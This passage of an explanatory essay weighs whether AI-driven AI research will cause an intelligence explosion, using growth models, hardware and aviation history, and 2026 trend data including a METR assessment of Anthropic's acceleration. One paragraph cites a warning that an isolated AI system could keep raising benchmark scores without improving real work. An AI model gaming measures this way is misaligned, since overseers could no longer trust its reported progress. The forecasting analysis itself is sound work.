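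The most detailed case comes from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expects AI to become central to AI research without causing a fast takeoff, because "loss and repetition" increase as a laboratory adds agents and compute. Lambert gives three reasons:

- AI agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. In post-training, over 90% of the difficulty lies in the last 1–3% of performance.
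- Copies of similar models tend to propose similar ideas. One researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people can use 30 or 40 well, and hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day.
- People will keep deciding who gets the computing budget.

Lambert expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in retrospect. Suppose that capability, A, would grow at a rate proportional to A² if no AI effort were wasted. Growth would be exponential instead if the useful fraction of that effort halved each time capability doubled, and linear if the fraction fell by three-quarters each time. Losses could grow fast enough to make growth linear if every agent needed a human supervisor. They would grow more slowly if AI learned to manage other AI. Lambert doubts that it will, but doesn't measure this.

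Some evidence suggests that losses are large while people remain involved. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they release software only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks, even if AI does every task they can specify. This is a sensible default for the next few years, but it doesn't show that the remaining human work will keep its share as models improve.

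Public opposition is another source of friction, and it could grow as AI advances because people react to rapid change. The physicist Theodore Modis argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) that society regulates runaway trends without anyone planning it. One example is American road deaths, which stayed at around 24 per 100,000 people a year for decades while the number of cars rose sharply. But the rate has since fallen to roughly half that, so society had not settled on a permanent level. Modis notes that opposition also slowed nuclear power. It could slow AI companies too, though the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

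### A high ceiling comes too late to change the run-up

To give the hyperbola A = 1/(1 − t) a ceiling M that slows growth gradually, multiply the speed of growth by the fraction of room left:

dA/dt = A²(1 − A/M)

The table shows the year in which capability passes each level.

| Capability | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.581 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.802 | 1.020 |
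| 10 | 0.900 | 0.902 | never |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.995 | never |
| 900 | 0.999 | 1.008 | never |

A ceiling of 1,000 removes the singularity but delays a hundredfold gain by less than two days. A ceiling of 10 delays a fivefold gain by 80 days and rules out anything most people would call an explosion.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several possible ceilings. The lowest might come from flaws in the AI that starts the process, or from missing training data. Neural networks and silicon chips have their own limits, which may be far below what better algorithms and hardware could do. Higher ceilings are set by the resources of a single solar system and the limits of intelligence itself. A growing system might also strain under its own complexity before it reaches any of these. Ord criticises the unstated assumption that an explosion would stop only at perfect rationality. Two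 explosions with different starting points could level off at very different heights.

Limits can also apply to the speed of growth. If capability can rise by at most a fixed amount per year, the curve becomes a straight line. If only the percentage growth rate has a maximum, the curve becomes an exponential.

### Ord's four phases

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely, and combines it with a ceiling to get four phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the research, each generation takes less time and the growth rate rises. Once generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at machine speed. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches its ceiling.

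Suppose, with invented numbers, that each round doubles capability. The first round takes 12 months, and each later one is 20% shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. Capability is capped at about a million times the starting level.

| Phase | Months | Doubling time | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | before 0 | 12 months | 1 |
| Acceleration | 0 to 56 | falls from 12 months to 1 | about 4,000 |
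| Machine speed | 56 to about 64 | 1 month | nearly 1 million |
| Plateau | after about 64 | none | about 1 million |

Without the minimum, the rounds would total 60 months and the singularity would come then. With it, capability at month 60 is about 65,000. The order of the phases depends on which limit comes first. If the ceiling were 1,000, growth would level off around month 54, before reaching machine speed, and the third phase would never happen.

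The second phase may have begun. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a METR report, which estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in the past year as they would previously have done in two. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. But the doubled pace could also be a one-time increase to a new steady rate. Lambert expects something similar, since automating engineering and routine experiments gives research a fixed boost and he sees no equally simple third step. In Ord's terms, that would be a short second phase followed by exponential growth not much faster than in the first.

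### Kurzweil's staircase and Modis's ceiling above it

Kurzweil agrees that every technology follows an S-curve. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum, and then transistors took over. In a talk published by Edge, Kurzweil describes Moore's law as the fifth technology to give computing exponential growth. On this view, each S-curve levels off, but the next one starts in time to keep total growth going.

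In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) disputes the last step, claiming that every exponential in a real growth process is part of an S-curve. He uses "Singularity" in Kurzweil's loose sense of very rapid change, so he is arguing against that as well as infinite growth. The later chapter adds that a series of small S-curves makes up one large S-curve, which also levels off.

Modis also concludes from his examples that an exponential that has begun to affect society seriously has at most a 14-fold increase left. He argues that a process below about 10% of its ceiling can't yet have such an effect, and compares it to a young tree that a rabbit can still eat. By the time an S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, a matching exponential is already 15% higher, and the difference is easy to see.

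The lower bound assumes what it is supposed to prove. A technology affects people through its actual size, not through its share of an unknown maximum. If AI's ceiling is a million times its present level, it can transform society long before it reaches 10%. Several of the chapter's own forecasts turned out too low:

| Quantity | Modis's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | At most 8 times the 2012 level | Nvidia's largest AI chip had 29 times as many in 2024 |
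| Americans online | Ceiling of 72% | Over 90% |
| People online outside the US and EU | 33% after ten years | Over 60% by 2022 |
| Life of each Windows version | Shorter and shorter after XP | Windows 10 lasted longer than XP |

He was partly right about chips. Transistor counts rose 29-fold, from 7.1 billion to 208 billion, doubling every two and a half years. That is slower than before, and the 2024 chip needs two pieces of silicon. He also expected new S-curves to follow after a pause. But he was wrong about when growth would run out, and most arguments about AI depend on that timing.

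World population shows why such ceilings are hard to estimate. Modis's S-curve for 1900 to 2009 levels off below 10 billion people, but his curve for the past two thousand years levels off at 1.75 trillion. Even the lower end of the second curve's stated 75% margin of error is more than 40 times the first ceiling.

Modis and Ord would also interpret shorter product cycles in opposite ways. In Modis's scheme, cycles are longest in the middle of the large S-curve, and if they later shrink to a third of that length, the technology is about 87% exhausted. In Ord's theorem, a singularity requires shorter cycles. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) reports that AI companies have been releasing models faster, which fits both accounts. To tell them apart, an observer also has to measure how much each release improves, because in Modis's scheme the gains shrink along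 with the cycles.

People who expect an S-curve often predict the bend too early. Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, gives the example of a team from the Wharton business school that fitted curves to METR's time horizons and predicted a slowdown. The next model was already above their curve. For a process nobody understands, Alexander suggests assuming that it will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If AI has been scaling for seven years, the chance that it continues for at least x more is

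7/(7 + x)

This gives a 78% chance of at least two more years and a 50% chance of at least seven. The rule is reasonable for someone with no other information, but forecasters know something about chip factories, electricity and company finances. Alexander agrees that a model based on such knowledge is better.

### Computing after clock speeds stopped rising

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second. Intel's fastest desktop chips went from 66 million steps a second in 1993 to 3.8 billion in 2004, a rise of 42% a year. At that pace, they would have passed 4,000 billion by 2024, but the fastest ran at about 6 billion.

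Heat stopped the rise in clock speeds. A transistor's power use is proportional to its capacitance, its clock speed and the square of its voltage. In each generation, engineers made transistors 30% narrower, which lowered capacitance and voltage by about 30% and allowed a 40% faster clock. Power per transistor therefore fell by about half (0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.48). Each transistor also took up half the area, so the heat from each square millimetre stayed about the same. By the early 2000s, engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors leaked too much current. At a fixed voltage, the same shrinkage and increase in clock speed would leave power per transistor unchanged and double the heat from each square millimetre.

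Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz version of its Pentium 4 in October 2004 and began selling desktop chips with two processors in 2005. Programmers then had to divide their work into parts that could run at the same time. By Amdahl's law, this helps little with tasks made up mostly of steps that must run one after another, and speed gains on those tasks have never returned to their earlier rate.

Neural networks suit parallel chips because matrix multiplication splits easily into calculations that can run at the same time. In 2012 researchers in Toronto used two graphics cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom. Nvidia's H100 runs at about 2 billion steps a second, roughly half the speed of the 2004 Pentium, but has nearly 17,000 small processors. The switch from faster processors to more of them made AI computing much faster, though this took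 about eight years to become clear.

### From larger models to longer reasoning

Language models changed direction more quickly. Lambert attributes the progress up to GPT-4 in 2023 to scaling to huge models, and the later progress up to 2025 to reasoning models, which use more computation on each answer. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. The model solved 74% of the problems on a difficult American mathematics exam, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o.

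Five months later, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then. It charged developers 30 times GPT-4o's price for input text and stopped offering them the model within five months. The new route was already open by then, so there was no gap in progress. AI developers still use the old route too, pretraining larger models and then adding reinforcement learning.

The new route needs extra compute for every answer and a steady supply of problems that developers can score. invertedpassion describes an industry, now worth about $10 billion a year, that builds simulated workplaces for AI to practise in. A company might hire an expert in cross-border buyouts to assemble documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI agents increasingly help with this work, which could make the next set of tasks cheaper, but each field still needs its own set and an expert's judgement about what counts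 as good work.

Lambert doubts that AI will find the next method by itself, because AI is better at improving a known method than at replacing it. This is the most important uncertainty in applying Kurzweil's staircase to AI, because if people still have to discover each new method, the time between methods may not shrink, however quickly AI exploits each one.

### Chinese laboratories under chip controls

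Governments can block a route too. In October 2022 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips at less than half the speed. A year later, new rules banned sales of the H800 to China as well.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. Its engineers reserved part of each chip to manage communication, did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and used a mixture of experts to save computation. DeepSeek put the cost of the final run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The H800's slow connections made these methods more valuable, but they also work on unrestricted chips. DeepSeek published them, so American laboratories could apply them to far more chips.

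Replacing Nvidia's chips altogether has been harder. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips and failed to complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's to run the finished model, which is less demanding. It has since adapted later models to run on Huawei hardware. The controls have therefore slowed Chinese laboratories and raised their expenses without stopping them. The delay is hard to measure because nobody knows what the same engineers would have done with better chips.

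### Why airliners stopped getting faster

The Boeing 707, which began carrying passengers across the Atlantic in 1958, cruised at about 900 kilometres an hour. A modern Boeing 787 flies at about the same speed. Alexander describes a similar plateau in the speed record for aircraft, which three or four successive technologies raised to about 3,500 kilometres an hour. The record has stood since 1976 because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next technology.

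Supersonic flight gave airliners another route to higher speed. Concorde, which entered service in 1976, carried about 100 passengers at twice the speed of sound. But drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, and Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet. The United States also banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and the last flight was in 2003.

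Aviation kept improving in other ways. New airliners burn roughly half as much fuel per seat as those of the late 1960s, and far more people can afford to fly. Most passengers cared more about the price of a ticket than about saving three hours, so manufacturers focused on efficiency.

### Detours, dead ends and an uneven takeoff

When one route to a goal is blocked, progress can continue if another route exists and someone gains enough to pay for the change. Faster computing and faster air travel were both physically possible. Computer buyers wanted calculations, and parallel chips supplied them at a price the buyers accepted. Airline passengers would have liked to arrive sooner, but not at Concorde's cost.

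Whether AI developers find a new route therefore depends partly on what customers and investors will pay for further gains. An AI system that could speed up most research would be worth an enormous amount, which gives developers a reason to look for one. But if most buyers decide that existing models are good enough, developers may concentrate on making them cheaper. Capability could then level off well below any technical limit, as airliner speed did.

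By Ord's theorem, a singularity can be impossible even if a new method always replaces one that runs out. Suppose each method gives a tenfold gain before it runs out, and switching to the next always takes at least a year. Capability can then rise at most tenfold a year on average.

Detours also make progress uneven, because a new method such as reinforcement learning seldom improves every skill equally. invertedpassion expects superintelligence to be "jagged", far better than people at some things and worse at others. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, warns that an isolated AI system could keep raising its benchmark scores without getting better at work outside the laboratory. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

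Different skills may reach human level at different times, so takeoff may not follow the usual picture of one curve that crosses human level on one date. Suppose ten skills matter, and each year one of them rises from far below human level to far above it within a few months. Each skill grows explosively, but their average rises in ten steps over ten years, which is close to a straight line. Lambert's nearly linear trend could therefore be right for the average even if some professions face a sudden change every year.

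## Whether measured AI progress is accelerating

The growth curves in the earlier sections predict different measurements over the next few years. The Epoch Capabilities Index is roughly logarithmic, since it rises steadily as time horizons grow exponentially. The table shows how each curve would look on such a scale. The last column assumes that every round of improvement multiplies capability by the same factor.

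| Growth in capability | Line on the index | Time per round |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Straight | Constant |
| Exponential with one speed-up | Straight, with one upward bend | Shortens once |
| Hyperbolic | Slope doubles whenever the time left halves | Shrinks towards zero |
| Logistic | Straight at first, then flattens | Lengthens |

Soon after growth has picked up, it is hard to tell a single speed-up from a hyperbola. Suppose the slope of capability on a log scale has doubled over the past year. If capability follows 1/(t* − t), the singularity is one year away, but if growth sped up only once, there is no singularity. The time per round would be a better test, but laboratories rarely publish it, and release dates are a poor substitute when projects overlap.

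### How to get an exact date from five metrics

Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, repeats von Foerster's exercise with data on AI. The five metrics are scores on the MMLU knowledge test, the number of tokens (pieces of text) a dollar buys, the gaps between major releases, the share of code that the Copilot assistant writes, and the number of research papers about "emergent" AI behaviour. Pedersen fits a hyperbola to each:

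x(t) = k/(t_s − t) + c

Here t_s is the date of the singularity, and k and c adjust the curve to the metric's scale. The resulting date is a Tuesday in 2034, and the essay includes a countdown to it in milliseconds. The essay is partly a joke, but Pedersen did actually fit the curves and explains the weaknesses of the fits.

The date that best fits all five metrics together is infinitely far away. A hyperbola with a very distant t_s is almost a straight line over a few years, and a straight line fits noisy data well. Pedersen therefore kept only metrics with a best fit at a finite date, and the count of papers was the only one that qualified. Removing it moves the date to the edge of whatever range the computer searches, while removing any other metric changes nothing. When a reader found three wrong MMLU scores, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond. The countdown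 therefore measures researchers' interest in a topic, as Pedersen admits, and not what machines can do.

The choice of scale matters as much as the choice of metric. Pedersen took the logarithm of tokens per dollar because one very cheap model would otherwise have dominated the fit. Without the logarithm, an exponential can look like a hyperbola. If a quantity grows at a continuous rate of b per year, the hyperbola that matches its current slope and curvature becomes infinite 2/b years from now. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That makes b about 2.6, so a hyperbola matched to performance per dollar in this way would always become infinite about nine months after the date of the match.

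### The trends up to November 2026

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a fairer test, which scores each curve on data that wasn't used to fit it. Epoch AI fitted eight curves, including a hyperbola, to the early part of a record and checked how well each predicted the next six months. It then added one more observation and repeated the process.

Three of the four metrics had accelerated by April 2026: the Epoch index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and a combined score on mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines fit each of the three best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. A single speed-up would produce this pattern. But several curves that keep accelerating fit individual metrics nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the growth rate precisely. The fourth metric, based on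 unusual machine-learning tasks that models attempt without outside tools, showed no acceleration. Progress may have sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

The Epoch index now has a longer record. Its highest score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record and also above the trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it about a week later. Five points is about four months of progress at the earlier pace, so the jump is weak evidence of acceleration and much too small to establish a new rate of progress.

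**Time horizons** have accelerated more clearly. The doubling times below follow from the horizons that Understanding AI lists for four leading models.

| Models | Change in horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to o1 (December 2024) | 4 to 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| o1 to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 40 minutes to 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3 to 12 hours | 3 months |

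Comparing pairs of models is crude, but other estimates also show a speed-up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. *METR Time Horizons* compares the old seven-month doubling time with a newer one of 3.5 months, which is more than tenfold growth a year. Early in 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached half that length in February, but warns that there are few of the longest tasks and that many of their human completion times are guesses.

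METR's tasks are now too short to show whether AI time horizons are doubling every seven months or every 3.5. From 12 hours in February, the horizon would reach 29 hours by November at the slower rate and 71 hours at the faster one, but none of METR's tasks takes a person longer than 30 hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the abilities that matter for AI research as rising quickly and getting harder to measure.

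**Cost and algorithmic efficiency** have improved very fast, but the published averages don't show whether the improvement is accelerating. In Epoch AI's September example, the cost per question of answering a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy fell from 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. That 750-fold fall is much faster than the average of 13-fold a year, so the choice of benchmark matters here too. Algorithmic efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, but either steady exponential growth or accelerating growth could have produced that gain.

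### Did Anthropic's progress double, and why?

The most detailed evidence on a single company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the doubling mentioned in the previous section. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. The public report centres on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

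Since October 2025, scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR's overall judgement is that the pace has doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate was just below 2 and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

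Anthropic's doubling may be a delayed gain from reasoning training, which OpenAI had already seen. In a late-2026 post, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress didn't change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once and then improved at a roughly constant rate. If AI assistance had doubled Anthropic's pace on top of the gain from reasoning training, one might expect Anthropic to have sped up twice.

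The best objection to reading the METR result as the start of an explosion is that progress may have sped up only once, to a faster but steady rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies that the public models alone are consistent with a single step, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. Including them raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. But a single step to a faster steady rate would also raise the estimate, so the public figures don't settle the matter.

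METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though less of it in late 2025. Most of its reasons are in the redacted evidence, which Anthropic said could help other developers. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but the compute that researchers use for experiments could still be a cause.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

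(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling the pace of software progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if compute stays the same, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. On this account, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. The argument relies partly on inferring Anthropic's behaviour from its incentives, but it exposes a real gap in the public evidence. It also matters for the feedback loop, because better software can't quickly produce more chips.

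AI's share can be converted into a speed-up by raising the overall acceleration to the power of that share:

| Overall acceleration | AI's share | Acceleration due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (METR's judgement) | 80% | 1.74 times |
| 2 | 50% | 1.41 times |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 80% | 1.31 times |

The acceleration due to AI is above 1 in every row, but a forecast based on 1.3 would be very different from one based on 1.7.

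### Why faster coding is not equally faster research

People who use AI at work usually report larger speed-ups than experiments find. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. METR later tried to update the result, but many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Their absence probably makes the measured speed-up too low. METR (2026) concluded in February that developers were probably faster than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much faster.

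In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents said AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers, perhaps because they knew about the trial. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. Such reports deserve some caution. METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and coarse questions.

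Even a real gain in coding speed shrinks before it reaches the capability of the next model. Suppose that AI makes coding ten times as fast, with these invented proportions:

- Coding is half of research labour. By Amdahl's law, research labour as a whole becomes 1.8 times as fast.
- Labour and experiment compute matter equally. With no extra chips, software progress speeds up by the square root of 1.8, or 1.35 times.
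- Software supplies half of the growth in capability, and larger training runs supply the rest. Capability then grows about 17% faster.

Human review can also reduce the gain. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) describes a study which found that coding agents produced more code but not more finished software.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards through similar steps. For capability to grow twice as fast without faster growth in training compute, software must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which requires labour to speed up by roughly the square of that factor. After allowing for uncertainty about AI's contribution, Cotra gets a labour speedup of four to nine times, but settles on about ten because researchers have already found many of the easier ideas.

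Cotra's estimate that researchers are ten times as fast is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report, which gives some support to both numbers. But her calculation starts from METR's doubling and assumes that research compute hasn't sped up. If reasoning training or extra chips caused much of the doubling, researchers could be much less than ten times as fast.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

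In September 2026, before METR's report, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam argued that AI's improvement loop isn't producing runaway growth. Naam accepts that AI already helps improve AI, and expects progress to be extremely fast compared with other technologies. But he argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, that ideas get harder to find, and that developers may need better AI just to stop progress from slowing.

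One way to interpret his estimate that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself is to trace the effect of a single doubling of software efficiency. If the loop sustains itself, that doubling leads to another. If the loop is five times too weak, it leads to a fifth of a doubling, then a twenty-fifth, and so on, for a total of 1.25 doublings including the first. If the loop is ten times too weak, the total is 1.11. At these strengths, AI feedback would make long-run software progress 11% to 25% faster than people and chips alone could make it. Ho and Whitfill's adjustment for compute, which cut the return on software to about 0.32, also implies that the loop is too weak, but by a factor of about three.

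METR's finding is the best answer to Naam's claim that there are no signs of runaway acceleration. It came out less than six weeks later and used data on unreleased models he couldn't have seen. A lasting doubling of software progress due to AI would imply that each doubling leads to half of another. That is a much stronger loop than Naam estimates, but only half as strong as a self-sustaining loop needs to be. A single year's data can also exaggerate the loop's strength, because a sudden increase in research labour can speed up progress temporarily.

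Defenders of a stronger loop have other evidence too. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that feedback from fully automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year, though the details of that finding are redacted. Naam himself says that better data are needed and that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

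Some of those data are starting to appear. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much AI research is done by AI and how laboratories divide their compute. The compute figures would help test Tadepalli's argument. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's essay on his blog, doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, because he expects AI to far surpass humans in most areas even without an intelligence explosion.

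### Full automation in 2027 or in 2040

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its timelines within days of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use the 1.7-fold figure for AI's contribution. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

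The table shows when several of their methods predict a superhuman AI researcher. "Research taste" is skill at choosing which ideas to pursue.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's record of which tasks AI does | Late 2027 |
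| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks. All the methods rely heavily on Anthropic's data, and the first two depend on how fast its models have recently improved. The full model also failed to predict that improvement. In August, even the version with Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, the group's most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. Restricting the model to matching runs therefore means relying on a few unusual runs to predict what comes next. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the predicted date moved later.

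Other measurements point to a slower pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared real progress with the group's scenario of a takeoff in 2027. They found that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to 75%. Yet the 1.7-fold acceleration would put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the same scenario. Both can be true if AI has recently become much more useful for research, but the comparison also shows that the new forecast depends heavily on a single finding.

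Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait, and in the November debate that Patel published, he gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. Some of the disagreement may come from the definitions, since a laboratory could automate its research years before machines could do every other job. Erdil still gave a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. This wide spread of dates fits the estimates of returns to research that he and his colleagues published, most of which had ranges that spanned the threshold.

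The Epoch index may help to show who is right within a year. It stood at 174 in November 2026, and the old pace of 14 points a year would bring it to 188 by November 2027. A pace 1.4 times as fast would bring it to about 194, and a doubled pace to 202. If the acceleration compounds, the score will be higher still. One release can move the record by five points, so the 1.4-fold pace would be hard to distinguish from the old one, though a doubled pace would be clear. A deliberate slowdown would spoil the comparison, and Anthropic has already postponed its next training run.
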